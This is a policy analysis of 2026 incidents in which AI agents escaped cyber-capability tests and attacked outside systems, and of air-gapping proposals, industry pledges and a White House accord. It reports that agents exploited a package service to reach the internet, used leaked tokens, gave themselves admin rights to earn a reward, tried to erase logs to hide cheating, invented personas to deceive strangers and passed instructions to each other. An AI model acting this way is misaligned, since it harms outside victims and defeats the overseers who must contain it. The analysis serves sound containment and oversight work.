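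The main audience is senior leaders who authorise such tests, including chief information security officers. This seems sensible, because AISI's engineers left a connection open deliberately. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier models and failed to reconsider it.

Before a test, organisations should work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should limit its permissions, give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. Afterwards, they should fix any weaknesses and use what they learned to improve later tests. The authors also caution against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's experiment with the explicit instruction not to attack supports this advice.

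The advice about planning would probably have helped AISI most. If its staff had listed what an agent could do with open internet access, the list would have included opening accounts and writing to strangers. Short-lived credentials would have helped less, because the agent opened its own GitHub account. AISI could already shut down the test, but it needed to know sooner that it should.

The Australian guidance's key actions include isolation as an emergency measure, saying operators should be able to cut off systems or stop a test when necessary, but they do not include a general air gap for cyber-capable models. The normal level of isolation would presumably depend on the analysis of what the agent could misuse, so an organisation might keep one agent offline and give another a few permitted connections. This is closer to the scientists' balance rule than to their air-gap default. However,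 the balance rule also applies to models in ordinary use, while the guidance does not cover production environments, where agents do real work.

The document is advice and creates no legal duty, though a court or an insurer might one day use it to judge whether a tester had been careful enough. AISI's changes are its own policy and bind only the institute. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day before the scientists' letter, the institute wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers. A private tester could therefore repeat AISI's July set-up without breaking a rule in either document. The institute hopes to develop best practice with the industry that could later inform formal technical standards. It relies on American companies for early access to their models, which may be one reason for this cooperative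 approach.

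## Would air-gapping have prevented the incidents, and what would it cost?

In all the cases that the five organisations disclosed, the models reached their victims over the internet, so an air gap would have protected every outside victim. That alone is a weak argument for the scientists' first recommendation, because keeping a model offline prevents anything it might do online, good or bad. It matters more whether the operators would have isolated their models correctly, and whether their tests would still have been useful. The cases compare as follows, taking "air gap" in the scientists' sense of disconnection from the internet:

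| Case | Did the operator intend internet access? | Did a barrier fail? | Would an air gap have stopped the harm? | Would the test still have served its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, agents could only use an internal package service | Yes, agents exploited flaws in that service | Yes for Hugging Face and other outsiders, but not necessarily for OpenAI's own network | Yes, probably better than it did |
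| Anthropic | No | No, the connection was already open | Yes | Yes, if the simulated targets had worked |
| Meta | No | No, a configuration error left the connection open | Yes | Probably, but Meta has said little about the exercise |
| Google | Reportedly not | No | Yes, though Gemini reportedly took nothing | Yes, the intended target was fictional |
| AISI | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, since AISI wanted to match a human attacker's conditions |

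An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, in circumstances much like Anthropic's. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) mentions another breakout at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, but gives no details.

The exception in OpenAI's row matters because agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. They might have done this without the internet if the cluster and the test had shared a network. Preventing that would have required a stricter air gap. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes a "true" air gap as dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other IT systems.

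### Barriers that failed and access that testers granted

OpenAI's agents were the only ones that had to defeat a barrier to get online. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent tried to reach the internet on 9 July and the company's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which was an exception to the general block. This is a good argument for allowing no exceptions.

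Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents access to such a service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some workloads needed software packages, and an internal service reduced direct contact with public sites. That was sensible, but ExploitGym has a fixed list of tasks, so the testers could probably have identified most of what the agents needed and copied it in beforehand.

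At AISI, the agents used a connection the institute had deliberately given them. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure", because the agents could do more than their task entitled them to. He reserves "containment failure" for breaches like OpenAI's, in which agents defeat security controls. He proposes passing on less power at every step, so that an agent never has more authority than the person or program that gave it the task. Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, also wants security teams to concentrate on access and permissions.

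A stronger sandbox would not have helped AISI, because its sandbox worked as the institute designed it to. The scientists' proposed default of air-gapping might have helped, because the evaluation team would have had to justify the network connection.

The tests at Irregular fit neither of Bhushan's categories well. No agent broke a barrier, and the developers say they never chose to grant access. Anthropic believed its models were already offline, so a rule requiring it to keep them offline would have changed nothing unless somebody had also checked that they were. Robert Costello of the technology company Merlin Group told Axios that he would expect frontier developers to lead in "designing systems that assume human error" (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026).

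An air gap makes checking easier because an engineer only has to confirm that there is no connection. Two companies could still misunderstand each other about who was responsible for this, but a short inspection before the first run would expose the mistake.

### Testing

The case for realistic testing is strongest at AISI. If an agent seems less dangerous in an offline test than it really is, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. The air gap would then have reduced the risk during testing but increased it after release.

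How much realism a test loses by being offline depends on what the testers want to measure. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit a particular weakness, but internet access gave the agents other ways to look for the answer, so an offline test would have been more informative as well as safer. The same is true of the exercises in which Claude and Gemini attacked real companies, because those exercises were supposed to score attacks on simulated companies.

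An air gap would have deprived AISI of some of what it wanted from its tests, but probably not all. Testers can copy in tools, manuals and catalogues of known flaws, which cover much of what a human attacker looks up. But they can't foresee every page an agent might need, and a stored page does not respond like a live website. They could estimate the loss by testing an older, weaker model with and without internet access. If it completed 50 of 100 tasks online and 45 offline, they would have a rough idea of how much offline tests understate a model's abilities, although a newer model might make better use of the internet.

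Some attacks also depend on people. An AISI agent tried to trick the maintainers of a software project, and nobody can measure offline how often strangers fall for such tricks. But testers shouldn't try them on people without their consent, and volunteers could play the maintainers on an isolated network instead.

For outside testers, the practical difficulties may be worse than the loss of realism. The model has to run inside the air gap, so the developer must either give the tester its unreleased model, which will raise worries about theft, or let the tester build the exercise on the developer's premises. Working there takes away some of the tester's independence, because the developer controls the building and the machines. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers avoid this choice by allowing a connection to the computers that run the model, which a strict air gap would prohibit.

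### Development

Developers need outside material for many training tasks. OpenAI ran some of its training without internet access and gave other workloads limited access to packages or the web. A model that customers will use for research has to practise searching. Stored copies of websites can replace part of the web, but they go out of date, and an agent can't use them to practise filling in forms or logging in to accounts.

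Agents also misused web access they were allowed to have. On 13 May, an agent in a training run with web access tried to use somebody's exposed Hugging Face access token to find a missing file. On 26 May, other agents with web access found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May are connected to the July breach. The May events received much less attention than the breach, but they support the scientists' view that the danger begins before the final hacking test.

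OpenAI's response to the breach gives some idea of how isolation affects research. The company initially blocked all outbound network access from the affected research system and later removed the package service from it. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". By late August, it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But it was also repairing flaws, retraining models and moving staff to safety work at the time, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from disconnection. A developer that planned for isolation from the start would presumably lose less time than one that had to rebuild in an emergency.

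Developers' own employees also use AI agents, especially for programming. If the default covered this internal use, the agents would lose access to online code, documentation and perhaps the company's other systems, which would slow much ordinary engineering, including security work.

Disconnecting a training system carelessly can provoke bad behaviour. The first known attempt to misuse OpenAI's package service came from an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on online files it couldn't open. Developers who take a training system offline would have to find every task that depends on online material, then either remove the task or copy the material in. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

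An air gap also has no effect on what a model learns. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on an imitation social media site that offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Nobody outside was harmed, and an air gap would have made no difference. But rewards like this can teach a model to break rules when it gets stuck, and the model keeps that habit after release.

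A developer that is alone in isolating its models risks falling behind its competitors. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argues in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own. A common default would ease this problem by slowing rivals as well, but it would help much less if some of the strongest rivals ignored it. In Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a computer security expert calls for regulation that balances safety against the speed of development.

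### Deployment

A literal reading of the default has its greatest downside in deployment. Customers mostly program with general-purpose frontier models, which by late 2026 are also very good at hacking. If all of these models count as cyber-capable, the default covers nearly every leading AI service.

Suppose a parcel firm pays for a coding agent, and a programmer there asks it to correct a fault that shows customers the wrong delivery date. The agent would typically work like this:

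1. The harness on the programmer's laptop sends the request and some of the firm's code over the internet to the model, which runs in the developer's data centre.
2. The agent looks up the manual for the software that handles dates.
3. It downloads a newer version of that software.
4. It changes the firm's code and runs the firm's tests.
5. It uploads the change to a code-hosting site, where a colleague reviews it.

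A literal air gap stops the agent at the first step. The firm could keep using the model only if the developer installed a copy on isolated computers at the firm. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, describing the machines that run the most capable models as "functionally supercomputers". A parcel firm couldn't afford one, and few developers would want copies of their best model in hundreds of offices. Some banks and government departments could perhaps manage it, but nearly everyone else would lose the service.

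Air-gapping would also remove much of what makes agents useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists querying external services and interacting with other agents among the ways agents complete complex tasks.

Three days before the scientists published their letter, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for something nearly as drastic as air-gapping. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) compares these agents to cars with defective brakes, which manufacturers have to recall until they can fix them. His proposal targets agents that can act online, so it would still allow a chatbot that only answers questions.

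The main weakness of the comparison is that the worst breaches came from models in tests, with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's preliminary results suggest that the harness and instructions from its public products make such attacks much rarer. Agents doing ordinary work have also overstepped, which supports Marcus. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions an Australian who lost a place on a gym's waiting list because of somebody else's AI assistant, and the agents that tried to hack Library and Archives Canada seem to have been doing historical research. But these cases caused little or no damage and don't yet justify shutting down services that many firms depend on.

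### Narrower readings of the default

The scientists may have meant only that a cyber-capable model's tools should not reach the internet, while customers could still talk to the model online. At the parcel firm, the agent would then work in a closed workspace with a copy of the code, the manual and approved software. An employee would upload the agent's finished change. The firm would lose some convenience, but the agent could still do most of the work.

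The second recommendation partly supports this reading, since the scientists contrast air-gapping with approaches that allow "greater access outside the sandbox". They seem to be thinking more about what a model can reach from its sandbox than about who can send it a question. But they define "airgapping" as disconnecting from the internet, and a model that receives requests from customers online is plainly connected to it.

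Alternatively, the default might apply only before release, to testing and early development. Much of the evidence outside the letter supports this. David Lie's remarks to BetaKit were about testing, and almost all the breaches the scientists could have had in mind happened in tests. Alspach (2026) observes in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that these cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test frontier cyber models.

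The wording of the letter is less clear. The scientists name deployment alongside development and testing. The three verbs may just describe the organisations, in which case the scientists don't specify when the air gap should apply. But they could easily have left out "deploying" if they had only meant tests, so its inclusion is still some evidence that they meant more than that.

The balance rule for internet-connected models gives another reason to doubt the literal reading. If no cyber-capable model could be online, the rule would apply only to weaker models, which are the least likely to cause a serious security failure, and the scientists would have devoted the most carefully worded sentence in their letter to them. The literal reading would fit the text if the air gap is only initial and the balance rule takes over afterwards. But existing services would still have to be withdrawn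 for a while, and the scientists give no sign of having considered such a large step.

Overall, the pre-release reading is the most likely, with the balance rule governing models that customers use. It also has the most benefits relative to its drawbacks. A developer could adopt it without waiting for the scientists to clarify what they meant, but could not claim that the text clearly supports it.

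### Engineering failure or misalignment

How much an air gap would help depends partly on why the incidents happened. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter, mainly blames engineering failures, according to a paraphrase in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" for the incident involving its models, arguing that systems in ExploitGym are built to get around restrictions and break into servers.

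Several security executives agree. Aviv Nahum of Above Security told Axios that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio said that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, the environment becomes the vulnerability. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, also held the company responsible. He told The National (2026) that if a chemical had eaten through its container and spilt into a neighbourhood, nobody would "marvel at the engineering of the new chemical".

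This view has a lot of merit, since it makes sense to start with the remedy engineers already understand. It also stops companies from presenting an embarrassing mistake as proof of how powerful their products are. Hulme, one of the experts Live Science interviewed about the Hugging Face breach, warned readers to separate the technical evidence from the "marketing narrative".

But Newport's description leaves out important parts of the agents' behaviour. Their instructions told them to use only the intended weakness, and some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide cheating from the automated grader, which a tool that simply carried out its hacking task would not need to do. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

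Cappos says models behave this way because they will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. Evan Peña of Armadin, a security start-up, told Axios that in one of the company's own tests, a basic capture-the-flag exercise, an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine to look for the flag on the system behind it.

Both sides could use another of Axios' examples. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said his team saw similar breakouts in 2019, when a prototype got past a badly configured firewall on a co-founder's home network and began scanning other systems. If practitioners knew about the problem seven years earlier, the large developers had little excuse for being unprepared. But the same behaviour in such different systems also suggests that it comes from pursuing goals at all and will return wherever the engineering is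 weak.

AISI's evaluation shows how the two causes can combine. Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the other models, which the open connection doesn't explain, but it could not have contacted anyone without that connection. The harm in this case depended on both the model's misbehavior and the connection the testers left open, so removing either would have prevented it.

The scientists accept both explanations, and the evidence supports them. If a test can run offline, the cause hardly affects the immediate remedy, because an air gap works whatever the model is trying to do. The dispute matters much more for products that have to be online, because engineers can restrict a model's actions but can't remove them all, and the remaining risk depends on how the model behaves.

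### How much isolation security experts want

Security experts disagree about whether tests need a full air gap. Harpreet Sidhu, Accenture's global cybersecurity lead, told Alspach, "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology stressed the need for safe places to test, which his company provides. All three firms sell security services or test facilities, so they would benefit if developers took this advice.

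Evidence from people without such an obvious interest supports the same conclusion. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) shared an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly defeated an ordinary virtual machine. The experimenter concluded that such machines have too many features an agent can attack. More isolated designs have been proposed. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) described one called Guillotine, an air-gapped system in which hardware enforces the limits and fail-safes like those in a nuclear power plant provide further protection.

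Other experts think established security methods are largely sufficient. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. He accepted that this would sacrifice some capability and speed but said such trade-offs were familiar. Antani and Peña would treat an agent like an employee who might turn against the company, limiting what it can do and recording every action.

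Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne objected that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could create a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the network would survive or how it would escape the police. The scientists' forecast is much more modest, but it is open to the same objection.

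Tait dismissed the fear that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because the machines they need exist almost only in data centres. He is probably right about the largest models for now. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to copy themselves elsewhere, because they could act on other people's systems while running on OpenAI's computers throughout.

An air gap is an old and ordinary security method, so the two groups are closer than they appear. They disagree about whether looser controls are good enough for a model without safeguards. OpenAI had network filters, monitoring tools and people on call in July, and its agents still got out. Arguably, OpenAI used these methods badly. Its staff let a suspicious test continue, and the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that they left a publicly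 known flaw unpatched in the operating system when they rebuilt the package service. But such mistakes also support the case for an air gap, which gives a hurried team fewer things to get wrong.

Green also mentions that OpenAI paused the training of its latest internal model in September, after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The company had announced stronger network controls only about a month earlier. Those controls may not yet have covered that system, but the episode suggests that closing the routes out of a connected environment one at a time is slow and unreliable.

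Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, wants operators to keep reassessing an agent while it works. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his criticism that OpenAI judged the risk only once, at the start of a long test, although an agent can acquire new abilities and access along the way. This is good advice for agents that have to be online, but during an offline test, an air gap protects outsiders even if nobody reassesses the agent.

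### What can still cross an air gap

People and data still have to cross an air gap. The software that testers carry in may contain flaws or malicious code. The results they carry out may include a program the model wrote, which would act outside the air gap if somebody ran it on a connected computer. A model could also try to persuade its operators to help it. This worry is no longer purely theoretical, because an agent at AISI invented several people to win a stranger's trust.

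These crossings are slow, and people can watch them. OpenAI's agents could fail thousands of times at Hugging Face and keep trying because each attempt took almost no time or effort. If an employee had to copy a file for every attempt to get something out of a test, an agent might get a few dozen attempts, and a second employee could inspect each file first. This protection would be far from perfect, but agents would lose the advantage of speed.

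Air gaps also tend to weaken over time. OpenAI's technical report warns that accidental security gaps often come from human error or several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. For example, someone might connect an isolated machine to install an update and forget to disconnect it. Regular inspections can catch this, and OpenAI recommends using AI agents to test continuously whether security guarantees still hold.

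Green's assessment of sandboxing identifies another weakness, that agents can spread instructions to one another. In a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026), Green compares the instructions that OpenAI's agents left for each other with a worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine. He argues that if email, chat messages and shared documents replace the package service, personal agents in everyday use have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". Green adds that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying malicious instructions, although he has not seen this outside research.

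Isolating each agent from the operator's systems is not enough if the agents can still reach each other. An air gap around the whole test would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, but they could still have built their message board inside it and attacked whatever else was there. Testers would also have to separate the agents from one another, for example by giving each its own copy of the packages. Personal agents are harder to protect because much of what people want them to do involves exchanging messages and documents.

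### Models that anyone can download

No developer can isolate a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can then run it, connect it to the internet and remove its safeguards. Furze reports that a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Air-gapping models at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented the theft.

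Air-gapping can be useful even though the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach abilities comparable to those of its July agents soon. But a company can use those months to repair its systems, and an air gap can keep the strongest models from attacking it by accident in the meantime. Deliberate attacks need a different remedy from accidents, and criminals' ability to download a weaker model doesn't excuse a laboratory whose own test breaks into a hospital or a software company.

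Developers of open-weight models could also follow the pre-release reading, by testing new models offline and delaying publication if the results were alarming. Under the literal reading, they could not publish a cyber-capable model during the initial period, because thousands of users would connect it to the internet within days. The scientists never mention open-weight models, although the decision to publish one matters more than any later decision about containment, because nobody can undo publication.

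## The voluntary commitments made by AI companies

The scientists can't compel anyone to adopt their air-gap default, so any developer that adopts it will do so voluntarily. AI companies made two sets of public promises in the seven weeks before the letter, and afterwards Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access. Reuters reported that the letter's signatories consider such promises inadequate. That claim does not appear in the letter, but it may still be true.

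### The industry letter of 27 August

OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense* one day after its review of the Hugging Face breach. Axios counted more than 100 companies among the supporters, while TechInformed counted more than 150 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and major banks. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) also names AMD, Cisco, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Hugging Face signed less than seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Google signed before telling the public about Gemini's intrusions.

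The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence almost as urgently as a live incident. Organisations should repair their most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the repairs work without interrupting essential services. They can use cheaper models to search widely and save frontier models for the hardest problems. If a water company can't update a pump controller without shutting off the water, it should protect the controller in other ways.

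Security companies should keep testing defences against the newest hacking abilities and help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools. The signatories would judge progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether repairs work. They want governments to coordinate the response, punish attackers and pay to defend services that lack staff or money. Crellin points out that the Trump administration had cut about a third of the staff at the cybersecurity agency CISA in the previous year.

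AI developers are asked to provide access to their models along with "significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially for poorly funded defenders. They are also asked to build security tools, make AI agents' identities traceable, share methods for continuous monitoring and privately report the flaws they find.

By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that companies like them should do these things, but Axios noted that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. "Significant funding" could mean $1 million or $1 billion. TechInformed noted that the letter also did not specify which signatories would provide the help. Nobody checks whether the signatories follow the letter's recommendations.

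The letter also does not cover containment. It is about attacks by other people, and the signatories never ask developers to isolate the models they test. Two of their requests, for traceable identities and continuous monitoring, come close. Traceable identities might have let Hugging Face find out several days sooner whose agents had attacked it, but only if the agents had kept those identities during the attack, and they were using stolen credentials. Continuous monitoring could also have helped, but OpenAI already had suitable monitors in July and did not run them on the test.

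### The case for giving defenders more access

The signatories argue for wider access because they expect attackers to obtain strong hacking models whatever the leading developers do. AI can find and repair old weaknesses faster and more cheaply than people can, which matters because many security teams are short of staff. Defenders who start early can fix many of these weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

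There is good evidence that the threat is near. Axios mentions an attack on US water systems that used an apparently AI-generated script. Crellin quotes a June warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Hugging Face also had trouble with models that refused to analyse the attack, which suggests that current restrictions can hurt defenders.

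The argument is weaker on repairs, because finding a flaw does not fix it. Suppose a model finds 500 flaws in a water company's systems and the company's two engineers can repair ten a week. They will need almost a year to finish, and until then the company has a list of unrepaired flaws that would be very useful to an attacker. The signatories seem aware of this, since they repeatedly ask for verified fixes and practical help as well as access.

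Wider access also creates more places where an agent could overstep its limits or somebody could steal a login. The signatories favour "trusted access programs", through which developers offer cyber capabilities to approved defenders. These programs limit the risk but don't remove it. A hospital that receives a hacking model needs to contain it as carefully as a laboratory does, but probably has fewer people who know how to do it.

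### The White House accord of 29 September

A month later, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Elon Musk for xAI; and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so the accord is not about the hypothetical technology that the Future of Life Institute wants to ban.

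Reuters still listed xAI as a signatory in October, while lists from December name SpaceX. Both names refer to the same business, so the six signatories did not change. SpaceX acquired xAI earlier in 2026, and the AI company became SpaceXAI in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026).

The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor and control their models, and an internal team will make sure these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from all these people and see that the company fixes any problems.

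Containment falls under the first layer. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording fits the summer's breaches well, and even AISI's incident, because the institute intended its agents to have internet access but not to attack strangers. The companies did not specify a method, so a developer could rely on an air gap, a filter or the model's own training.

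The companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment" but did not mention testing, when nearly all the known breaches happened. Their promise about hacking is not limited to those stages, and they probably meant it to include tests. But an auditor who followed the monitoring promise literally could leave out cyber evaluations, where models often run without their usual safeguards.

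The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord. OpenAI's managers did not learn everything their staff knew about the message board, and Anthropic did not know that some of its tests were online. A competent outsider might have found either problem. But each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the results. The public may therefore never see an audit, even though the signatories say the arrangement will give the public confidence in their technology.

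A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Its internal team and board committee are supposed to make sure the problem is fixed, but *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* notes that there is no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims, so a company might still get into legal trouble for inventing an audit, though probably not for commissioning a weak one.

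### The deadlines announced on 3 December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House announced five deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
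- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the August letter. On 1 January anyone can ask Meta or Nvidia for the name of its auditor. It will be harder to judge the quality of the audits. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

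The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the deadline for setting the standards. This could work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, though they would then be judging rules they helped design. The board committees may meet before any auditor has reported, and would then have little to review except plans.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Containment is therefore part of the work due by January. But the standards are internal, and the White House has not announced a common minimum, so one company could meet the deadline by requiring an air gap for every cyber evaluation and another by accepting a single software filter.

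### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires in one respect. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The announcement came two days after the scientists' letter, so Anthropic had almost certainly arranged METR's access before the letter came out.

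*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar agreements in mid-November between OpenAI and METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Each of the four organisations has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

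Investigators from METR and Redwood arrived after the Hugging Face breach and stayed only briefly, which limited their investigation. Long-term access could solve this problem. An assessor already at OpenAI in May might have heard about the message board when OpenAI's staff first saw it. Even now, an assessor there could miss such a warning if it fell outside the agreed scope.

The evaluators' examination of containment depends on that scope at OpenAI and presumably on METR's priorities at Anthropic. They can publish a serious weakness if they find one, which gives the company a strong reason to fix it, but they can't order the company to stop a test. Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers and METR's staff do not.

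Some redactions are necessary, because a report on a weak sandbox could help an attacker and transcripts may contain private data from the victims of a breach. But readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. Evaluators could help by stating publicly whether the redactions changed a report's meaning.

The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" for its third layer, so Anthropic and OpenAI may argue that they have already met the requirement. That would be reasonable if the evaluators specifically checked containment controls, but studying a model's reasoning does not show whether the test network is closed.

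### Why promises might not be enough

The summer's breaches show that developers handled containment poorly when it was largely up to them. Several developers used Irregular's test environments without making sure they were offline, and OpenAI restarted its tests days after agents had taken control of part of its infrastructure. The breaches came before the August letter and the accord, so they aren't evidence that either failed.

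In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* describes them as an immediate measure before a longer effort to get Congress to pass laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), they were to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact plan for holding the companies to account. Paul Scharre, quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

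Three years later, four of those seven companies signed another voluntary agreement, in which they wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The accord is more concrete than this history suggests, especially now that it has dates, but a voluntary arrangement meant to be temporary could still last a long time.

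PBS reported that the companies that made the 2023 commitments had also agreed to publicly report flaws and risks in their technology. Google was one of them, but it later decided that Gemini's intrusions did not require public disclosure. It could argue that the promise covered general weaknesses, not individual incidents. The promise is vague, and nobody has the authority to decide whether that interpretation is correct.

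The economic argument for binding rules is that developers save money by taking risks that other people bear. Suppose that isolating a test costs a developer £10,000, and that without isolation there is a 1% chance that the model will do £5 million of damage to an outside company. The expected damage is £50,000, so isolation is worth the cost overall. But a developer that pays for none of the damage is £10,000 better off without it. Bad publicity gives developers some reason to isolate tests anyway, since few companies want to be in OpenAI's position in July, but that incentive is weak if nobody finds out about the damage.

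A law could require isolation directly or make the developer pay for the damage. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, favours the second approach. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody can prove it was careless, which Desai argues would shift risk from the public to the companies. In the example, the developer would face an expected bill of £50,000 and choose to isolate the test. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, partly to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

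However, liability depends on victims knowing whom to sue. If they trace only one intrusion in ten, the developer's expected bill falls to £5,000, and skipping the isolation is again cheaper. This is a realistic worry, because most of the companies that models entered from Irregular's test environments do not seem to have noticed. Liability would need reliable disclosure to work well, while a duty to isolate tests could prevent harm even when victims notice nothing.

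Internal teams also may not be able to do the job alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report appeared on the day OpenAI signed the accord. An internal team can find a problem and still be overruled by managers who want to release a product. An outside auditor who reports to a board committee would be harder to ignore, but the board can still decide to do nothing.

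Finally, voluntary commitments apply only to the companies that make them. Microsoft and Amazon joined the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories. Nor is Irregular, whose test environments played a part in many of the breaches. A law could cover every developer and testing company operating in a country, but would have little effect on developers abroad.

### Speed, expertise and honesty

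Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that legislation is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. A law that required a particular kind of sandbox in 2026 might still require it in 2028, even if it had become useless by then. OpenAI announced new containment rules less than seven weeks after the breach, and few legislatures could act that quickly. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve.

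This is a good objection to detailed technical laws, but a much weaker one to a law that requires a particular result, such as a duty to check before every cyber evaluation that the model has no unintended route to the internet. That duty would still make sense if the technology changed completely. The accord has not been especially fast either, since four months will pass between the signing and the deadline for minimum standards.

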